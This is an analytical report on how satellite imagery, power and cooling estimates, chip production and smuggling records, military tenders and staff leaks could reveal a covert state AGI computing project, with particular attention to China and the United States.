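IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than that equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. By default, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

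One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives the towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion (3 gallons per minute for every 4,396 watts of heat). Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building's computers could draw between 175 and 210 MW.

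Few estimates are this close. Judging by the product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate. At sites where Epoch's researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it on the same sites. They think an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

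Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size, but they might have missed an error half as large.

Analysts can reduce the error by combining sources. Epoch's researchers had six estimates for the data center that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Abilene, Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. Several came from direct reports of the site's power capacity, but at a covert site analysts would have little besides the cooling equipment and the substation.

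### From megawatts to chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that each H100 and its share of the server need about 1 kilowatt, so 100,000 H100s need about 100 MW. According to Epoch AI, the whole site typically needs 1.3 times as much, or about 130 MW.

This figure is slightly low. Epoch's chip formula adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which, combined with a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, raises the total to between 137 and 160 MW. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, or 150 MW per 100,000 chips.

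Newer chips do more computing for the same power. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* puts the Utah site at 151,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) with 133 MW of IT power, or 0.88 kilowatts per H100e. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. If that projection is right, 100,000 H100e will need about 44 MW by then, and a building with enough power for 10,000 H100s could run the equivalent of 23,000.

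A fixed amount of compute therefore gets easier to hide every year, which helps a state that expects to reach AGI with a modest amount. A project that wants to lead the field doesn't benefit, because leading projects' compute is growing faster than chips' energy efficiency. The biggest data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million if the trend continues. Even at 0.44 kilowatts per H100e, that run would need 1.1 GW, about eleven times as much as the leading clusters of 2024.

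The computing power of a hidden site is harder to estimate. For a known company, Epoch's researchers infer the chips from records of which companies own which models, but there might be no such record for a secret government site. Without one, cooling for 100 MW of IT power could mean about 114,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at Eagle Mountain's efficiency or about 229,000 at the efficiency projected for Omaha. If the power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range widens to about 80,000 to 320,000. A rival would know that the site was large but not whether it had more computing power than the rival's own site.

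Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Researchers have since answered this argument fairly well on power, but only partly on chips.

### Signs that a site is running

Cooling equipment shows how much power a site can use, which may be more than it actually uses. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* gives average consumption as 60–80% of capacity. A finished building may also stand empty while its owner waits for chips or a grid connection.

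At Eagle Mountain, Epoch AI identified two working buildings from the cars parked at their entrances and from colored smears on the cooling fans. The smears appear because a satellite camera records different colors a moment apart, so a spinning fan blade is in a slightly different place in each color. Seeing them requires a sharp picture, and they show only that the fans were turning when the satellite passed.

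Thermal imagery is more direct because it records heat instead of reflected sunlight. Warm roofs, chillers and substations should stand out at an active site. The Federation of American Scientists recommends thermal satellites as a subject for future research and points to HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026. Its pixels are as small as 3.5 meters, which is enough to tell neighboring buildings apart. Epoch's researchers already use some thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started up, but a drone has to fly close to the site, which a hostile government would not allow.

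Nobody has yet publicly shown how well thermal satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other hot sites, such as steelworks, power stations and cement plants, across a whole region. Heat also doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

### Electricity records and private power plants

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after closing time. A utility that searched its records for large, steady loads would find most of its data centers, but also smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, including some of up to 500 MW.

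Foreign governments do not normally have these records, but the public at home may have many of them, at least in the United States. Memphis Light, Gas and Water published a satellite image of Colossus that marked an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. Later images show a third substation about as large as the second. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement.

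An operator can stay out of the utility's records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten rightly call this kind of concealment relatively straightforward at any scale, but it doesn't hide the power plant itself. Gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks and large air inlets, and operators tend to line the turbines up in neat rows. Photographs taken from a chartered plane on March 31, 2025, show 35 turbines at Colossus, while xAI's permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI removed some, and an image from that October shows 12.

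The Colossus flight would not have been possible over a closed military area, but satellites can also count turbines. The generators don't have to be next to the computers, though. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi. An analyst who finds no power plant beside a suspicious building has to trace its power cables, which is hard if they are buried.

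The best place for a government to hide its chips may be a site that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminum smelter or an existing commercial data center, where neither the substation nor the electricity bill would look strange. At a smelter, it would still need to add rows of chillers, which smelters do not have.

### Searching a country and checking one site

Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. The table is based on their account of what a facility housing undeclared chips looks like from outside.

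| Compute | Power draw | Equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100e | about 0.1 MW | A few air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

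At 10,000 H100e, the mismatch between the building's size and its cooling reveals the site. The chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100e doesn't have this mismatch.

The researcher Joshua Clymer has built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. They caution that the threshold comes from this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. If a state is hiding a site, they think nobody can rule out one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although hiding 100,000 would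 be difficult.

The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful. In a report focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, it warns that analysts who don't know where to look may fail to identify even these, because the buildings can be too generic. It considers automated detection mostly an idea at present. Clymer's result does not show that automated detection would work across a whole country, since a program can recognize every data center in a sample and still raise far too many false alarms at that scale.

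The reason is the base rate, the share of examined sites that are covert projects. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount. Suppose a rival has a list of 1,000 candidate sites, one of which is a covert AGI project, and a test that flags 90% of covert projects and 2% of the other sites.

- The test flags the real project with a probability of 0.9.
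- It also flags 2% of the 999 innocent sites, or about 20.
- The rival has about 21 flagged sites, and the chance that any one of them is the project is 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 4%.

Even with a test this good, 96% of the flagged sites would be false alarms. The search would still help by cutting the list from 1,000 sites to 21, few enough for an intelligence service to examine closely. But a government that sabotaged a flagged site without further checks would almost certainly hit an ordinary data center.

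If a second test with the same error rates were applied to the 21 sites, it would have an 81% chance of leaving the real project on the list, along with an average of about 0.4 innocent sites. A site flagged by both tests would be the real one about two times in three. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. A commercial AI data center has the same chillers, flat power draw and warm roof as a secret one, so three tests based on those features could all be wrong about the same building. A purchase record or an account from someone who had worked there would be better independent evidence.

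A positive result is much more convincing when a site is already under suspicion. The test in the example has a likelihood ratio of 90% ÷ 2%, or 45. If a defector's report had given one site a 20% chance of being the project, a positive result would raise that to about 92%, compared with 4% in a blind search.

Some tools are useful only for checking a site that is already suspected. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from compressors and fans, even at underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby. Intercepted network traffic is a weak clue at best, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, and an operator can disconnect the training network from the outside.

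The price of satellite images matters much less to a state than to a newspaper. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that price, one complete picture of China would cost about $144 million, and sharper images would cost several times more. A large intelligence service can afford this and also has its own satellites. It is more likely to be limited by the time it takes to investigate false alarms.

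### How much public tracking depends on permits and announcements

When Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. By mid-2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

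Epoch's database, one of the best public records, is missing roughly half of the world's AI compute, and almost none of the missing compute belongs to anyone trying to hide it. Much of it is missing because Epoch's researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. They also say that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a great deal of compute. A site's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that someone is concealing it.

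Permits provide much of the information that satellites cannot. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators and the power of each, along with the site's address, owner and blueprints. Permits are also the main way to learn of a data center before construction begins. But the rules vary by place, and not every local government puts its permits online.

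The gaps are considerable even for companies that hide nothing. Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) maps 1,416 data centers using permits. It found permits for 56 Equinix sites, 29% fewer than the 79 that Equinix says it had built or under construction at the end of 2025. Another operator, QTS, objected that Business Insider's estimates of its electricity use overstated its current use because they project future use.

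A government could exempt its own project from permits and order the builders not to announce anything. Analysts would then lose most of the leads they use to find sites, but they could still measure the site if they found it. A missing permit could even attract attention in the United States, where a gigawatt-scale building without paperwork would be odd, but it would mean much less in China.

Coverage of China is far thinner. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data, shows 86 sites, only three of them in China, and attributes the low Chinese count to the limits of what outsiders can verify from open sources. A stricter size requirement does not explain the count, because Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

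By contrast, Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Strider sells intelligence on foreign competitors, but the count comes from a research institute with ties to the Chinese government. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the 250 may be small or may never open. Still, China has announced far more sites than outsiders have measured, so a covert project there would sit among many partly documented sites.

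### The Beijing military complex

One site has drawn a public claim that it may hide an AGI project. The Financial Times reported on January 30, 2025, that China was building a military command center southwest of Beijing, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. The site covers about 1,500 acres, and US intelligence officials believed it would shelter military leaders during a war, including a nuclear one. Renny Babiarz, a former US satellite intelligence analyst, told the newspaper that satellite images suggested several underground facilities linked by passages, according to Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025).

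Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports that a former US intelligence official expected the complex to replace a Cold War bunker in the Western Hills as China's main wartime headquarters. Signs at the site prohibited drones and photography. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details. Construction has continued since then. Images up to the spring of 2026 in Al Jazeera's Arabic-language report *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026) show concrete structures and roofs nearing completion and fewer cranes than before.

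The AGI claim came later, from Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, he suggested that the complex could hide a data center for training AGI. The article probably first appeared in China-Russia Report, a newsletter he edits, and he presented it as his personal opinion. In what he called a preliminary, non-specialist review, he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He thought the complex was probably a command center as well.

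He argues that the site would suit such a project because it is large and heavily guarded, has a military purpose that explains the guards, and has a lake that could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He compares its 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The 92-acre figure probably counts only the buildings, since the Federation of American Scientists describes the project as almost the size of Manhattan.

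None of this makes an AGI project much more likely, because a command center would have guards, tunnels and a ban on drones whether or not it also had a data center. Webster adds, correctly, that China would try to conceal any evidence if it were committed to a covert program, but it would also try to conceal what happens at every other closed military site.

Releasing a data center's heat into a lake might not hide it from a thermal satellite. The 130 MW of heat from 100,000 H100s would warm a small lake of a million cubic meters by almost 3°C a day if the lake lost none of it. The lake would lose heat to the air as it warmed, but it might still appear warmer than its neighbors. A gigawatt would warm it almost eight times as fast.

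Webster's idea is therefore speculation, although outsiders could test parts of it. A command center needs electricity and cooling, but far less than a gigawatt of either. It would not easily explain high-voltage lines, a very large substation, rows of chillers or an unusually warm lake.

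## What chip sales and production records reveal

A rival that can't find a hidden data center can still try to work out whether any chips are missing. Many companies can put up a large building, but very few can make a leading AI chip. If analysts knew how many chips the factories had made and how many were running at known sites, the difference would be the most a covert project could have, but they know neither number exactly.

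### Why chips are easier to count than buildings

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. These companies design their chips and pay others to make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that are necessary for AI chip production.

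Chip supply narrows again after the silicon is made, when packaging and memory are added. Manufacturers can make a single piece of processor silicon only up to about 850 square millimeters, so designers fit more computing into one chip by placing several pieces side by side on an interposer, a base layer that wires them together. They also add high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large pieces of silicon with eight stacks of HBM, according to Epoch AI.

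Only a handful of companies make HBM or do this kind of packaging at scale, so analysts can check a chipmaker's output against what it receives from them. Each Blackwell uses eight stacks of HBM, so a company that has received eight million stacks can't have made more than a million Blackwells.

### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart imagine that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and one of them wants to cheat. The cheating state could use distributed training, in which several data centers work on one model. It could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. A state could afford this even if the split made training 30% more expensive, but it would still need all 100,000 chips.

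The other arguments for monitoring chips rather than inspecting data centers are more practical. In 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every data center would waste most of their time. Some data centers also run classified government networks, and no state would want to let inspectors into those. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor from the start.

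Under one proposed scheme, inspectors would first find out where the chips are, either from declarations they can verify or by counting chips as they leave the factory, and then use cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Alternatively, each chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer from somewhere else.

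Scher and Thiergart also recommend watching data center construction. Most of their scheme needs the cooperation of the country being watched, and no agreement to cooperate exists. For now, a rival has to rely on sales records, customs data and the occasional inspection.

### How the count works today

The basic sum is simple:

chips produced − chips located = gap

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s because most seem to be newer models. The gap doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them, and *Diversion and resale* allows for the possibility that none went to China.

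A year later the public still doesn't know where the chips are. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry had spent months investigating without establishing whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had shipped any chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a law firm to make a full inventory. These investigators know the company, the seller and the sites, none of which they would know when starting a search for a covert project.

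Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are. Most of the hardware billed to Singapore, for example, never entered the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue but used only 1% of the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

Inspections can also miss chips that have been moved. In a case against three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, American prosecutors allege that inspectors in August 2025 counted non-working dummies, and recorded 2,107 servers, after the real ones had left for China. Prosecutors also say that a recording from that December shows people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that one of the three men pleaded guilty in November 2026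 and another has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, the official record listed chips as located after they were gone, and so understated how many were missing.

Even an honest count goes out of date quickly. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the total has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a month-old count would miss about 2 million.

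The US government is trying to get better records. A rule announced on November 16, 2026, requires licenses to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Foreign data centers will also need a license to rent a Chinese company more computing power than about 760 H100s provide.

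### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Smuggling shows how well chip counting works when someone is trying to defeat it. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers began with chips leaving the legal market. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, nearly 90% of them in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. The researchers reduced this total for claims that may be false or overstated, then increased it for undetected smuggling. Their central guess is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, but they consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

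The guessed detection rate affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged total really reached China, the true amount would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the researchers based their guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other estimate starts with dealers inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds about a fifth for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median is 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

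*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate covers only 2024 and counts AI chips of all kinds. Its model simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large orders directly from server builders, and send some of the chips to China.

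The headline figures differ in both period and unit, so they can't be compared directly. A newer chip can also count for much more than one H100e. Epoch AI converted the 2024 figures to the same terms:

| Smuggled in 2024 | CNAS median (90% range) | Epoch AI median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |

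CNAS's and Epoch's estimates for 2024 are fairly close, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS. Most of Epoch's larger total comes from 2025, when smugglers moved more chips and about half were Blackwells.

### What missing chips would tell a rival

Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) wide. That is about thirteen times the size of the biggest data centers of mid-2024 and about half of what Epoch expects the largest training run of late 2027 to use. A covert project with several hundred thousand H100e could be hidden within that range, but one with Berg and Ho's 27 million could not, because that is more than the whole world had at the end of 2025.

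Knowing that hundreds of thousands of chips are missing gives a rival some warning of a secret state project, even without an exact count, but the warning is weak. Chinese companies want banned chips for ordinary business, so the gap would be large with or without such a project. In the terms used for satellites, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A sudden jump in the gap, or evidence that one buyer was behind much of it, would be a stronger warning.

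Another reply is that the smuggled chips are mostly spread among commercial buyers rather than held in one secret cluster. Press reports collected by Epoch AI support this. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. One of the largest known orders, for $120 million, went to a maker of electrical appliances. At 300 chips an order, a state would need more than 300 orders to collect 100,000. It would also end up with a mixture of models that Nvidia won't service.

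Reporters can find chip dealers because dealers advertise. A state that imported chips for its own use would have no reason to advertise, so an estimate based on dealers would largely miss it. In the biggest cases, the final user of most of the chips is not in the public record.

There is at least one alleged exception. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a California technology company. An FBI official said the man had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of export-controlled technology to the Chinese government. At the price per H100e in Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case, $300 million would buy about 17,000 H100e, far too little for a leading training run. The allegation is unproven, but it suggests that the state buys some smuggled chips itself.

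Governments may also know more than the public does. In the Super Micro case, according to Epoch, the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the main buyer long before the indictment made the case public.

### Two ways to estimate China's total compute

A state could also take chips from companies that obtained them legally, so a rival needs to know how much compute the country has altogether. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the supply and gets about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

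| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. They are also the least useful for a covert project because they are in other companies' buildings. Without them, the total is about 1.8 million H100e. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, similarly thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

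ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* instead estimates China's chip stock from the work that China's models do. In it, Nick Corvino estimated that answering users and running other AI services keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000. He added 128,000 for training, extrapolating to other developers from the chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for one model, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China owns are in use at any moment, which implies that China owns 2.8 million H100e.

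The two ChinaTalk writers didn't share their results until both had finished, but the match is less impressive because the demand estimate depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use. If that share were 25%, the estimate would fall to 2.2 million. Corvino's range of 10% to 30% gives estimates from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

The demand method would be even less likely to reveal a secret project. About 2.2 million H100e, four-fifths of its total, are chips that Corvino assumes are idle, in transit or in reserve. If a secret project used half a million of them, nothing he could observe would change. He allowed 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses, but called this his least certain figure and noted that military AI leaves almost no public trace.

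### Chips made in China

When a country makes its own chips, many of the records that analysts rely on don't exist. A chip made and used in China needs no export license and appears on no Nvidia invoice. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese-made chips relies heavily on company reports and stock-market filings, which the government could order companies to change or withhold.

A rival would then have to estimate output from the factories themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of them a year, but it also has other customers to supply.

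A small error in such an estimate could hide a lot of compute. Suppose SMIC made 20 million Ascend pieces a year and diverted 2% to a secret project. The project would get 400,000 pieces, or about 134,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's rating for the Ascend 910B. A foreign analyst would probably not notice, because the share of pieces that work varies by much more than 2%.

Memory is a useful check as long as China has to import it. That check is getting weaker. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses memory that Huawei designed itself. Chinese chips still have drawbacks for a leading project. Huawei's network for linking them has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A project that used Chinese chips would need more of them and more power, which would make its buildings easier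 to see.

### What Chinese military tenders disclose

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests for equipment. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States banned from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177 of them, and the H100 in 58.

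The records are detailed. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on infrared and electromagnetic modeling. Some buyers wanted Nvidia chips inside Chinese-brand servers to make the purchase look domestic. Others rented computing time. WireScreen found a contract worth about $2.8 million under which military users send their work to a commercial data center, so no chips change hands.

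None of the contracts WireScreen describes is on the scale of an AGI project. The largest, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers for the National University of Defense Technology. If each server held eight chips, the cluster would have about 3,800. Nvidia made the same point about scale to the New York Times, saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

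The small quantities don't rule out a larger program, because a state wouldn't use public tenders to buy chips for a project it wanted to hide. McFaul and Bresnick say the documents can't show how many American chips the PLA uses. The tenders are better evidence of how military buyers get around export controls, and a covert project could use the same shell companies and rental contracts.

In several of the tenders, the PLA also seeks systems built on DeepSeek and other commercial models, and McFaul and Bresnick know of no government effort that is ahead of the companies. This is only slight evidence against a secret Chinese project with much better models, because the state could keep such models from ordinary units, just as the US kept the Manhattan Project's purpose from most of its army.

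### Chips that are already in the country

The United States government could get chips for a secret program without smuggling them: it could buy them from Nvidia, rent them from a cloud company, or use emergency powers to take them over. A foreign rival might count every chip correctly and still not detect the program, because the chips would be in the American data centers where the rival expected them to be.

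How much other people noticed would depend on the size of the project. At the prices in the Super Micro case, a million H100e would cost about $18 billion. When factories can't meet demand, more chips for one buyer mean fewer for everyone else, as IFP points out about sales to China. But a million H100e was only 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or about two weeks' growth in that stock. Cloud customers might wait longer or pay more, and they would probably blame the general shortage.

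If a cloud company ordered the chips, suppliers would see little, because the order would look like any other. The company's investors would see the spending, however, and would become suspicious if a new data center earned nothing. The government would therefore have to pay rent, and a payment of several billion dollars is hard to keep out of a public company's accounts. The accounts still might not show what the customer was doing. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would answer. They could be just as discreet about a government customer.

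The government could not secretly take enough chips from companies for a project of the size Berg and Ho describe, because those companies' customers would lose services they had paid for. A few executives can keep a contract quiet, but they couldn't explain away a shortage that large.

Rivals also differ in how well they can count each other's chips. Under the November rule, chips bound for US-headquartered companies in the five countries don't need a license as long as the exporter reports the shipments, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Those reports go to Washington, but China has no similar right to information from Nvidia, so it would have to estimate American compute from public accounts, factory output in Taiwan and its own spies.

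## What staff, budgets and leaks reveal

Satellite pictures and chip counts can show that a country has compute nobody can account for, but usually someone with inside knowledge has to reveal what it is for. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the purpose of the Soviet biological weapons program, and Klaus Fuchs revealed that of the Manhattan Project. The chance of a similar leak from an AGI project depends mostly on how many people have to know its purpose, which is far fewer than the number who work on it.

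### How many people a project needs

The best public evidence on research staff is the contributor lists that companies publish with new models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies described 85, 222 and 712 of these people, respectively, as core contributors, but they define the term differently. The GPT-4 count also leaves out Microsoft, which supplied the infrastructure.

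The lists for Chinese models are shorter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, counts 199 people for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. It estimates the combined research staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Even fewer people are essential to a project. In 2025 David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a leading model.

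A state project would therefore need a few hundred researchers and engineers, and would want some of them from a group small enough that its members know one another. The other groups are larger but know less:

| Group | Rough number | What they would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers who train the models | 150–1,250 | The purpose, at least in outline |
| Data center operators and guards | Hundreds per site | That the site is secret and runs AI |
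| Builders | Thousands per gigawatt | Location and size |
| Employees of chip and equipment makers | Up to a million | That somebody ordered the parts |

The figures for operators and builders are guesses based on the size of commercial projects. The figure of one million is the combined workforce of companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Huawei, and most of these employees do not work on AI chips.

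The chance of keeping the program secret can fall sharply as more people learn its purpose. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it. A circle of 150 would have a 64% chance of keeping the secret for three years, while a circle of 1,250 would have about a 2% chance. Real leaks aren't independent, since one grievance can spread through a whole team. A government would also choose its 150 people partly for their discretion, and could watch them much more easily than 1,250.

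Measures that hide a project from satellites tend to increase the number of people who know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an underwater data center, which is very hard to see but which only a few companies know how to build. Employees of those companies could then reveal the project. Splitting the chips among many small sites also involves more people, because each site needs its own staff.

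### Traces that researchers leave

Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to leading AI models, chip design or chip manufacturing. They think other countries could track these people to check that none is working on a covert project. The draft treaty would let the United States and China interview researchers and monitor where they work. Without a treaty, a rival has to rely on professional profiles, conference programs and gossip.

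Gossip in San Francisco may be quite a good source of information. Harris and Harris say they were getting updates on companies' private training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with no official role. If the US government hired fifty well-known people away from the leading companies, their friends would probably start asking questions within weeks.

In China, analysts could look for missing researchers by comparing the contributor lists of successive DeepSeek papers. If thirty core contributors disappeared at once and didn't turn up at another company, that would be worth investigating. A few disappearances would mean very little, because AI researchers often change jobs and some join startups that say nothing about their work. DeepSeek could also hide departures by continuing to list people who had left.

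Missing papers, the clue that Flyorov noticed, are now weak evidence of a secret program because AI companies hold back advances from publication anyway. In 2023 Google DeepMind told House lawmakers that it was rethinking what to publish because of how China would use its research, according to The Washington Times (2024). A productive researcher who stops publishing and has no known new employer is stronger evidence.

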